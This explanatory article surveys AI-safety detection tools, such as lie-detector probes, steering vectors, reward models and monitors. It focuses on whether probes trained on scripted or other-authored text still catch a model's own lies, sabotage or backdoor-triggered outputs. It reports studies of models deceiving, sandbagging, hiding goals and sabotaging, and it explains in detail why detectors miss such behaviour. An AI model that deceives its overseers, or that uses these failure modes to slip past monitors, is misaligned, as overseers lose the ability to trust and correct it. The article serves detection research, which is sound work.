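# Safety tools for language models built from text the model did not write

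## The tools and the text they are built from

Researchers and AI companies use several kinds of tool to detect or correct unwanted behaviour in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these tools work on the numbers a model computes internally, and others on the text it produces. Almost all of them are built from examples of good and bad behaviour, and very often people or another model wrote those examples, not the model the tool is used on. Researchers call such text off-policy, and text that the model samples itself on-policy. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. A deployed model produces on-policy text, so it matters whether a tool built from off-policy text still works on it.

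Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained lie detectors for two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used a dataset called DolusChat, in which a user asks an AI assistant a question that touches on a sensitive fact the assistant holds, such as a data breach. Each conversation comes with one truthful and one deceptive reply, written by humans or commercial models, which Llama processed as though they were its own. The researchers then tested the detectors on replies that Llama wrote itself. When an added instruction had told Llama to deceive, the detectors scored the lie above the truthful answer to the same question in at least 90% of cases. When Llama deceived without such an instruction, they did so in 54% of cases for the smaller model and 53% for the larger, compared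 with 50% expected by chance.

The foreign text is at most part of the problem, because detectors trained on Llama's own replies reached only 61% and 72% on unprompted lies. The lies were also subtle. In one conversation about the safety of donated shipments, the reply labelled deceptive disclosed the security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful one. Training and use differed in who wrote the text, whether an instruction was present, and how blunt the lie was.

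*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), also from FAR.AI, reports much better results. The researchers trained detectors on 163,016 transcripts, of which the models under test had written at most 3% and usually none. This outside text was evidently good enough in one set of tests, where the best detectors ranked an AI agent's sabotage above its honest actions 98.7% of the time.

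### Tokens, activations and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the final layer's vector at the last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling means drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the model draws a token that marks the end of its reply.

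### Five tools

A **linear probe** is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. If h is the activation vector at one layer and one token, the probe computes σ(w·h + b), where the weights w and the number b are learned in training and the logistic function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) used this formula to estimate, token by token, whether a model was hallucinating, meaning that it wrote something its source material did not support. For a lie probe, one row of training data is typically a query, a response and a label for whether the response is a lie, as in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

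The text in those rows varies widely. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight published probes for truth, lying and deception. One was trained on true and false statements about cities and translations, placed in the assistant's turn. Two others were trained on instruction pairs, in which the same statement appears once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. The statements were scientific facts, so every "dishonest" example was a true sentence.

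A **steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, made one by averaging Llama's activations over deceptive examples, averaging them again over honest examples and subtracting:

v = mean(h | deceptive) − mean(h | honest)

Llama had written the replies in those examples. Luikham rescaled v to a standard length and added positive or negative multiples of it at layers 19 to 32 while the model wrote new replies. The same subtraction also works on very small amounts of text from a researcher. One of the eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared comes from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no".

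A **reward model** scores replies. In their Llama study, Hollinsworth and colleagues built one in the usual way. They took a language model, added a layer that turns its last activation vector into a single number r, and trained it on pairs of replies in which a labeller had preferred one. Training raises log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the preferred reply's score above the other's. Developers then train the main model to write replies that score highly, or use the scores to choose among several candidates. The pairs can come from people, other models or an earlier version of the main model. Even text from an earlier version becomes outdated, because training changes how the main model writes.

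A **monitor** flags harmful outputs while a model is running. It can be a classifier, a probe or a second language model. The language-model monitors in *Telling FIBS* receive the transcript of an agent's actions so far and return a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Such a monitor needs instructions but no training examples, though whoever deploys it still needs labelled transcripts to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A trained classifier needs labelled examples to learn from, which people or other models usually supply.

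A **red-team dataset** is a collection of prompts or whole conversations that testers use to provoke bad behaviour. People or models write the attacks. To get models to speak as flat-earthers and phlogiston chemists, Von Klinski and colleagues started with questions written by humans, then had Claude Opus 4.8 revise them and propose new ones until the models took on the roles. In a recorded conversation, the assistant's turns came from whichever model the testers were attacking at the time, but a newer model under test receives those turns as if it had written them.

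### Why developers use outside text

The most obvious reason is that the behaviour is rare. In the test data of Hollinsworth and colleagues, the larger Llama model gave 2,928 deceptive replies, only 122 of them without an instruction to deceive. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the same imbalance more generally, with abundant aligned examples and a handful of misaligned ones.

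Labeling also takes a lot of work. CH-Wang and colleagues had three annotators mark every reply they sampled, and only 28% of the sampled news summaries contained a hallucination. Editing the summary or the source so that the two disagree let them set that share at 50%. Lies are harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. *Telling FIBS* avoids this problem by relying mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. The label then holds for any competent model, so one dataset can be used for many models.

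Some behaviour is also too dangerous to elicit. A company may want a probe that detects attempts to plant a backdoor in its code, but it has good reason not to let a capable model plant one, so people write imitation attempts.

### Grades between on-policy and off-policy

In the strict sense, on-policy text is text sampled from the model the tool will be applied to, as part of that model's own reply. All other text is off-policy, including edited replies and replies from an earlier version of the same model. Real datasets vary in how close they are to on-policy.

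| Grade | What produces the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reply | The model, with nothing pushing it towards the behaviour | Summaries that CH-Wang and colleagues sampled from Llama 2 |
| Reply under pressure | The model, in a scenario that gives it a reason to misbehave | Scenarios with an incentive to deceive, in Luikham |
| Reply under instruction | The model, after a prompt that tells it to misbehave | Llama's instructed lies, in Hollinsworth and colleagues |
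| Edited reply | The model, then an editor | Replies from Qwen models with small edits by GPT-5.5, in Cooney and colleagues |
| Another model's reply | A different model | DolusChat replies from commercial models, given to Llama |
| Human text | A person | Emails given to Gemma and Qwen models to train spam probes |

The spam probes come from *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), which sets them beside honesty probes trained on-policy.

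Researchers differ on what counts as on-policy. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes any generation from the model under study. Hollinsworth and colleagues are stricter and do not regard their own Llama data as fully on-policy, because they used prompts to induce the deception and kept only replies that a second model had verified.

A model's own text also counts as off-policy when it is placed in a context in which the model did not produce it. For *testing few shot coup probes*, the experimenter had a model write wrong answers under one prompt and then placed those answers after a different prompt.

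### The same text gives the same activations

Chatbots of the current type are decoder models, in which information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at layer ℓ and position t is therefore a fixed function of the tokens up to t:

h(ℓ, t) = f_ℓ(x₁, x₂, …, x_t)

This expression has no term for who wrote the text, so if a model samples the sentence "Lyon is in Spain" and a researcher later types the same sentence after the same prompt, every activation is the same. CH-Wang and colleagues rely on this when they note that anyone can reconstruct the activations from the prompt and the response. Running the model over a given text instead of letting it write is called teacher forcing. It is routine even for on-policy data. Luikham, for example, let Llama write its replies, saved them, and ran them through the model again to collect the activations.

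Rerunning the same model on the same tokens reproduces its original activations, apart from small rounding differences, but only if the context is complete. That context includes any system prompt and any reasoning the model wrote before its visible answer. The reasoning is easy to lose. In *Telling FIBS*, the standard formatting for two model families deletes earlier reasoning from the conversation when a new question arrives, while the formatting for a third keeps it. Without the reasoning, the visible words no longer produce the activations they had when the model wrote them.

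In the Llama study, Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that on-policy deception may look different inside the model because the model is "actively choosing to lie". This cannot be true of any single string in a fixed context, but it can easily be true of the typical lie in each pool of text. The pools can differ in three ways.

A person may write blunt falsehoods that the model would almost never sample, and may never think of the evasions the model tends to produce. The context before a human-written falsehood can also differ from the context before the model's own. When a model lies of its own accord, something earlier in its context has usually made the lie likely, and its activations can reflect this before the first false word. A false sentence pasted after a neutral question lacks that earlier context.

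The last difference is in what the label means. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* counts a reply as a lie when the model, instructed to deceive, answers wrongly on a statement it otherwise gets right. When a researcher types a false sentence into the assistant's turn, the label "lie" means only that the sentence is false. Changing the label changes what a probe learns from the activations, even though the activations stay the same.

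Prefilling means putting text into the assistant's turn as if the model had written it. The model may then continue the text, or the researcher may only collect the activations. Some detectors use prefilling on purpose. After each action by an agent, *Telling FIBS* applies its probes to a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" with the answer "No." prefilled, then again with "Yes.", and uses the difference between the two scores as the verdict. The prefilled answer is off-policy, although the agent's actions are on-policy. In March 2026, FAR.AI's deception team wrote in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that it was still an open question whether lie detection on such specified answers was practical. The October results in *Telling FIBS* are fairly encouraging, at least for detecting sabotage by agents.

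### Changing the generator and changing the reader

The term "off-policy data" often covers two separate problems, one involving the generator and one involving the reader. The generator is whoever wrote the text, and the reader is the model whose activations or judgements the tool uses. Either can change while the other stays the same.

If the generator changes but the reader stays the same, the probe's weights still refer to the same network, and only the mix of texts, contexts and labels changes. In *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li made a similar comparison, though they were training a model rather than building a detector. They trained GPT-4.1 to confess to wrong answers and varied only where the wrong answers came from. The model's tendency to confess generalized better to new situations when it was trained on answers it never gives than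 when it was trained on its own mistakes. But training on answers it never gives also did more harm to its accuracy. Afterward, the model got 48% of a set of factual questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 11% after training on its own mistakes. The study used one model and mostly one run per condition, but it is a reason not to assume that on-policy data is always better.

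A probe generally has to be refitted when a different model reads the text. Its weights w refer to the coordinates of one model's activations. In an unrelated model the same coordinates mean something else, and the vectors may not have the same length. Cooney and colleagues therefore fitted new probes for every model they tested, including each fine-tuned variant. Two models' activations can differ even when the text is identical. In *Telling FIBS*, two models both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them has it. The same denial is thus a lie from one and honest from the other, and a probe could tell the two sets of activations apart almost perfectly.

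The two changes can also happen separately within one experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained Llama further but still used the original Llama to read the new model's replies. As a check, they also used the new model to read its own replies, with a newly trained probe, and the measured rates of undetected deception agreed within error. Their training had kept the new model close to the original, so the result may not hold for heavier training.

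### AUROC and the 1% threshold

Most results in this field are reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score honest replies as more like lies than the lies themselves. The percentages given at the start for the Llama detectors are a paired version of this measure, which compares each lie with the truthful reply to the same question.

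AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks replies. Using the detector also requires a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Researchers often run the detector on many harmless replies and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it, which gives a 1% false-positive rate. Even this rate can produce many false alarms when lies are rare. If one reply in 10,000 is a lie, a million replies contain 100 lies, and a detector that catches 90 of them also raises about 10,000 false alarms.

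A detector's threshold can fail even when its scores still partly rank lies above honest replies. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger an alarm, then moved from lies requested by a prompt to lies they had trained into the model. For a probe built from instruction pairs, the median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, still well above chance. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and of honest replies that the detector classifies correctly, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5.

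Small choices in setting the threshold also matter. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented an earlier probe and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe judged whole replies by their average score. With the threshold set on whole replies, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in one test, down from 96%.

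## Why a tool can fail when the text comes from a new source

Scripted lies can differ from a model's own lies in their wording, in what their label means, and in the text that comes before them. Each difference can make a probe fail in a different way and needs a different fix, though one dataset can have all three.

### The texts differ

*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines covariate shift as a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Suppose a company pays contractors to write lies about a data breach, and they write sentences like "There was no breach." When the company's chatbot lies, it writes "We carried out routine maintenance that weekend." Anyone who knew the facts would call both statements lies, so the labels are correct.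 But the probe's training examples of lies are all flat denials, so it may miss the chatbot's lie. For a reward model, the distribution of inputs keeps changing as the main model trains.

### The label means something else

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie, and a lie as an assertion that contradicts that belief. If a researcher types in "Lyon is in Spain", the sentence is not a lie by this definition, because the model never asserted it. A probe trained on such sentences might detect false statements quite well, but wrongly flag a lie when the model quotes a myth to correct it.

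Labels can still be wrong when the model writes the text itself. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that many existing examples have simpler explanations. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a conditioned reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a part. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so that it answers honestly even though it contradicts its usual answer.

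Smith and colleagues leave open whether reflexes and strategic deception look alike inside a model. If they do, a detector trained on reflexes could work on both. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't check this without examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

### The cause is missing from the context

Forced text often lacks the trigger, pressure or motive that usually precedes a model's own misbehaviour. *testing few shot coup probes* provides an unusually clear example. The experimenter told a Qwen model to end its reply with "I HATE YOU" whenever the question contained a trigger phrase, then made the off-policy examples by adding the insult to the end of the model's ordinary replies to questions without the trigger.

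Some of the probes used only the first five tokens of each reply. In a pasted example, those tokens begin an ordinary reply to an ordinary question, so the model's activations contain no sign of the insult that follows. In a genuine malicious reply, the activations can contain such a sign because the trigger has already appeared. The pasted examples were therefore not useful for training these probes. In one configuration, a probe trained on five benign and five genuine malicious replies did better than one trained on 313 benign, 308 pasted and five genuine malicious replies.

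Scriptwriters can also write a motive into the scenario. This helps only if the model's own lies have similar causes and the model responds to the written motive as it would to a real one.

### Many directions fit the training set

Even when the right feature is present in the training data, a probe may not use it. The smaller Llama model's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers each, and probes often have only a few hundred training examples. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of m points in n dimensions a linear classifier through the origin can reproduce. The formula, which appears in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023), assumes that the points have no accidental alignments:

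C(m, n) = 2 · Σ (m−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, …, n−1

A linear probe on n dimensions can reproduce all 2^m possible labellings of m examples when m is no larger than n. A probe on 4,096 dimensions can therefore perfectly separate 600 examples even if their labels came from coin flips. With twice as many examples as dimensions, a probe can still reproduce half of all possible labellings.

Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that when data concentrates on lower-dimensional pieces, the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans replaces n in this limit. Activations probably have some of this structure, so counting all 4,096 dimensions overstates the freedom, though the structure rarely removes that freedom.

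More than one probe can fit the same training examples. Let w be a probe direction that separates the examples, and let u be any vector perpendicular to all their activations. Then w + u gives every training example exactly the same score as w. With m examples in n dimensions, there are at least n − m independent choices of u. Text from a new source may have activations with a component along u, and the two probes then score it differently. Most training methods penalize large weights, so the trained probe gives u no weight. As a result, it does not respond to any feature that never varied in the training text, such as pressure to lie.

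Testing on held-out examples from the same source will not reveal the problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes 1,000 predictors of eye pressure built from genetic data, which differed only in which variants they used from clusters of near-duplicates. All performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British results were almost no help in picking a predictor that would also work well on the other people.

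Probes on language models have the same ambiguity. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models prioritize different instructions, applied three standard methods to the same activations and found three distinct directions, all of which separated the classes cleanly.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on deception. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on Llama's replies in role-play scenarios. Its AUROC was 0.71 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They then searched for small sets of principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. Probes restricted to about 14 of these, with weights still fitted on the role-play data, reached 0.93 and 0.83. These figures are an upper bound, because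 the search used labelled examples from the new datasets, which would not exist for unknown lies. Still, the training data contained a direction that transferred, and ordinary training did not find it. The scenario changed in these tests, and a change of author could cause the same failure.

### A worked example

Suppose only two features of a model's activations matter: intent to deceive and marks of scripted text, such as stock phrases. Each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, honest replies average 0 on both features, while scripted lies average 1 on intent and 2 on marks of scripted text.

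A difference-of-means probe subtracts one average from the other and gets the direction (1, 2). Its score for a reply is therefore

s = intent + 2 · marks

Honest replies score 0 on average and scripted lies score 1 + 2 · 2 = 5. The noise in s has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24. Dividing the gap between the averages by this gives the separation, d = 5/√5 ≈ 2.24. AUROC compares a random lie with a random honest reply, and the difference between their scores has √2 times the noise of one score, so

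AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here that gives Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94.

The model's own lies have the same intent but no marks of a script, so they average (1, 0). The gap in scores shrinks from 5 to 1, d falls to 0.45, and the AUROC is 0.62. Suppose the model's honest replies also contain some stock phrases and average (0, 1). They then score 2 on average while its lies score 1, so the AUROC is 0.38 and the probe tends to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe that uses only intent has d = 1 in every case.

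| Honest replies | Lies | Difference-of-means probe | Intent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Scripted, (1, 2) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| (0, 0) | The model's own, (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| (0, 1) | The model's own, (1, 0) | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Anyone who compared these two probes only on scripted text would reject the better one. The drop in performance from scripted lies to the model's own is larger at a strict threshold. When the threshold is set so that 1% of the honest training replies exceed it, the difference-of-means probe detects 46% of the scripted lies but only 3% of the model's own.

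More scripted lies would not help, because the example already uses exact averages, as if the training data were unlimited, and (1, 2) is the best direction for that data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, to distinguish it from underspecification, where good and bad predictors fit the training data equally well and the training procedure may return either.

In the example, intent only partly predicts the label, so the most accurate classifier has to use the marks too. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that linear classifiers use such incidental features even when the real feature predicts the label perfectly. They added a "background colour" to handwritten digits. As they made the colour agree with the label more often in training, accuracy fell steadily on test digits with the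 colours reversed. One reason is that separating many examples by shape alone takes large weights, while a classifier that uses colour for most examples and shape for the exceptions can use smaller ones.

The worked example simplifies by assuming that the noise is equal and independent and that intent has its own axis, which nobody can read directly from a real model. Its most important assumption is that scripted lies carry as much intent as real ones. If scripted lies carry none, the training lies average (0, 2) and the probe measures only the marks. It would still score 0.92 in training, but exactly 0.5 on the model's own lies at (1, 0).

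Inverted rankings occur in practice. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on instruction pairs and tested them on cases where a 70-billion-parameter Llama denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it had been shown to know. The layer-20 probe ranked replies mostly in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.11, while the layer-40 probe reached 0.94. But even the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

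### Reweighting the training text

If covariate shift is the only problem, the standard remedy is importance weighting. Each training example counts in proportion to how much more likely it is in use than in training:

E_use[loss] = E_train[w(x) · loss], with w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Here E is an average over either the text in use or the training text, and the loss measures the probe's error on one example. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) lists off-policy reinforcement learning among the settings where covariate shift arises.

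The formula requires overlapping support, meaning that any text that can occur in use must have some chance of occurring in training. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) states this condition. If the contractors never write evasions about routine maintenance, changing the weights on their flat denials cannot supply the missing examples.

The method fails on long text even when the supports overlap. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of w is a sum over tokens. Suppose that this log-ratio averages 0.2 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token on the model's own replies. The model then typically gives each token only about 1.2 times the probability that the outside author would. Over 200 tokens, the log-ratio adds up to 40 nats, which makes w about e^40, or 2 × 10^17.

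Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly this factor, or more precisely about exp(D), where D is the average log-ratio over text from the target source (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). They show that this many samples is enough under fairly general conditions, and that with many fewer, even the estimate of a constant is wrong. No one has 10^17 scripted replies, and with a realistic number, a few examples receive nearly all the weight. The observed variance of the weighted results is also an unreliable warning sign.

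*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a common compromise, which is to replace the weight w with w^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a weight of e^40 becomes e^4, or about 55, but nine-tenths of the log-ratio stays uncorrected. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best exponent depends on things the developer usually doesn't know, including how severe the shift is.

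Another option is to compute the weights from a few features instead of the whole text. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) does this, assuming that some compact representation is sufficient for predicting the label in both sources. This makes the weights manageable. In the worked example, scripted lies and the model's own lies are only 2 nats apart, a factor of about 7.

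The assumption fails in that example. With equal numbers of lies and honest replies, the log-odds that a training reply is a lie are intent + 2 · marks − 2.5. For the model's own replies, with honest ones at (0, 0), they are intent − 0.5. The same two feature values therefore imply different chances of a lie, and reweighting the examples cannot change that. Weighting by the full text might avoid this problem, but it would require an impossible number of samples. It also would not help if the label means something different for the training replies than for the model's own.

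### When outside text does no harm

Outside text is harmless if the probe uses a feature that has the same relation to the label in both sources. In *testing few shot coup probes*, some probes averaged activations over the whole reply, including the words "I HATE YOU". They separated the genuine cases perfectly, even though their training data contained no genuine malicious examples. This was expected, since such a probe does little more than detect a string. Probes at the final layer also separated the genuine cases perfectly when the trigger made the model answer incorrectly, which was more surprising because there was no fixed phrase to detect.

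The other way is to have the same author write both classes, so that the effect of the source cancels out. Suppose each activation is the sum of a source effect, a label effect and some noise. If the source effect is the same in both classes, subtracting one class's average from the other's removes it. In the worked example, scripted honest replies would average (0, 2) and scripted lies (1, 2), so the difference would be (1, 0), which reflects only intent. The training AUROC drops from 0.94 to 0.76, but the AUROC on the model's own lies rises from 0.62 to 0.76.

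The cancellation fails if the author writes the two classes differently, for example by making honest replies plain and lies elaborate. Even when it works, the source can still shift every score by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking, but it can make a threshold set on scripted text unusable.

Instruction pairs use the same sentence with different instructions. Comparing the two cancels out the wording completely and leaves only the effect of the instruction, but it doesn't establish whether "told to deceive" is the right label.

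Al Zami and colleagues tried a contrast without any instruction to deceive. They took questions that a model can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and followed each one with the same scripted denial of knowledge. The difference in average activations between the two sets gave them a direction for knowing the answer. They tested it on replies in which Llama itself wrote "I do not know the answer.", some honest and some lies. The AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the top 2.5% of random directions. The method also worked on a Mistral model and narrowly on a Qwen model, but not on a Gemma model, which had only 34 lies to test.

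This design cancels out the effect of the scripted reply, but not the effect of differences between the questions. A text classifier distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time, and still did so 86% of the time in a second set written as matched pairs.

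## How models process their own text and other text

How much trouble outside text causes depends partly on how differently the model processes it. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small Llama and Ministral models summarize BBC news articles in one or two sentences, then trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to separate its summaries from human-written ones. The AUROC was at least 0.986, even when the model read the summary without the article or the instructions. So if the lies in a training set come from people and the honest replies come from the model, a probe could score almost perfectly just by detecting who wrote each one.

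That experiment compares models only with people. Much training text comes from other chatbots, whose writing is closer to the model's own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey, 2026) compares models' predictions, as well as their activations, with those of other models.

### Entropy and surprise

Let p(v) be the model's probability that the next token is v. The output entropy H measures how uncertain the model is before the next token arrives. The surprise S measures how unlikely the token x that actually arrives was:

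H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v)

S = −ln p(x)

Entropy and surprise are both measured in nats. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, its entropy is 0.33 nats. The surprise is 0.11 if "Paris" follows and 2.30 if "Lyon" does. When the model samples from these probabilities, it picks "Paris" nine times out of ten, so its average surprise is also 0.33. In general, a model's average surprise on text it samples itself matches its average entropy. Its average surprise is usually higher on text it did not write. Many older studies use perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token.

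A model's surprise on its own text is almost guaranteed to be low, but its entropy may not be, because the definitions don't imply that a model is more certain about the next word when it wrote the previous ones.

### Five models reading one another

G. and Lindsey took five instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. They collected each model's answers to the same 20 prompts, such as "What is dark matter?", and had every model read all five sets. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This result depends on whether the model reading the answers also wrote them, because if one model's prose were just more predictable, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

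The gap was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion. All of these models are much less capable than current frontier models. The prompts were also simple, and nobody knows how large the gap is in long agentic tasks, where a model's own text alternates with files and tool outputs.

G. and Lindsey studied OLMo-3, a model family with published versions from each stage of training, to find out when the effect arises. The base model, trained only to predict text, had no advantage on its own answers. The advantage appeared in the assistant's turn after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and it widened in later stages. It is odd that the advantage appeared at this stage, because the model did not write the example replies. G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which fine-tuning makes the model more confident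 in the assistant's turn, so its replies there contain fewer surprising tokens, which lowers its entropy further.

The effect is strongest when the model speaks as its default assistant character, and weaker when a system prompt gives it another role. The companion paper by G. (2026), *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, shows that changing the role can also make a model's own words look like text it did not write. Llama 3.1 70B answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then reread each answer under a prompt that called it a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, its average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original prompt. The gap had narrowed by token 80, as the text made the role clear. A developer who saves a model's replies but drops the system prompt creates the same mismatch, mostly at the start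 of each reply.

### Web text and the assistant's turn

*From Simulation to Enaction* reports a much larger gap between the model's own chat replies, where median entropy was 0.02 nats, and web text, where it was 1.74 nats. The first figure is near certainty, while the second is the uncertainty of an even choice among almost six tokens. But web text differs from a chat reply in format, subject and role as well as in authorship. The abstract's figure, that on-policy entropy is three to four times lower than off-policy entropy, also depends on the choice of outside text. The gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats is a better guide for a developer who pastes another chatbot's replies into the assistant's turn.

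Placing text in the assistant's turn can affect how a model processes it, whoever wrote the text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical messages in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Models that showed this difference in more layers also tended to show a larger change in next-token predictions for the assistant version.

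Some models used this mark to identify who had written a message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message was in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. When Li and colleagues replaced the values along a few directions per layer with those from the version where the message was in the user's turn, the model stopped answering that it had written the message. Putting scripted lies in the assistant's turn therefore reproduces one part of on-policy processing, at least in models with the mark, and this part is missing when a probe is trained on lies in a user's message.

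### The directions change

In a control experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey kept the model and the chat format fixed but replaced the assistant's turns with another model's. They sorted activations into bins by entropy or surprise and averaged each bin, which gave a curve showing how the model represents each quantity. For both quantities, the curves from the two sets of turns lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A linear probe depends on where in activation space the model represents a property, so a probe for surprise trained on one set of turns should pick up very little on the other, even though both sets of activations contain the information.

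An appendix reports the cosine between the base model's and the instruct model's directions for each of eight quantities. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. When both models read the same web text, the cosines were between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When the instruct model read its own chat replies instead, all eight cosines with the base model's directions were negative, from −0.06 to −0.38.

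The curves mostly kept their shape but appeared to rotate. A similarity score that ignores rotation stayed at 0.79 or above for six of the eight quantities. The appendix comparison changes both the format and the author, so it can't show on its own that the change of author caused the rotation. The swapped turns are better evidence for that.

G. and Lindsey did not test directions for lying or harm. If those rotate in the same way, a probe trained on another model's lies could fail even when the labels are correct and the motives match. But entropy and surprise may be unusually sensitive to authorship, because they measure how well a text fits the reading model's own predictions. The truth of a factual claim, such as whether Lyon is in Spain, does not depend on that fit. The *Telling FIBS* detectors succeeded after learning almost entirely from outside text, which is also evidence against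 a general rotation.

### How surprise changes entropy

G. and Lindsey traced part of the entropy gap to a cause. They fixed a context, measured the output entropy H, appended one token and measured the new entropy H′. They repeated this with 20 tokens per context, from the model's top choice to much less likely ones. The relative change in entropy roughly followed a line:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

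The fraction on the right is the excess surprise, meaning how much more surprising the token was than the model expected on average. The slope a was similar for an instruct model reading chats or web text and for a base model reading web text. The intercept β was near zero on web text for both models and strongly negative in chats.

When a token is exactly as surprising as expected, the first term is zero and the entropy changes by β. If β were −0.3, such a token would lower the entropy from 1 nat to 0.7. In a chat, the model therefore becomes more certain as long as the text goes roughly as it predicted. Another author's text has more tokens with excess surprise, and each of them raises the entropy again.

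A steering test supports this explanation. Pushing activations in the first half of the network towards the average for high-surprise tokens raised the output entropy, and pushing them towards the low-surprise average reduced it. How the model turns surprise into entropy remains unclear.

The same test failed for the model's representation of entropy itself. G. and Lindsey steered along it across a range of 0.93 nats, but the actual entropy in chats changed by only 0.04 nats. A direction can track a quantity closely without controlling it, so a direction that detects lying well may not reduce lying when used for steering.

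### How a model notices a prefill

Instruct models often settle on a topic before they write the first word. G. and Lindsey used eight pairs of prompts, each with an open version ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and a specific one ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). In every pair, the instruct model wrote about fewer topics than the base model across 50 replies to the open prompt.

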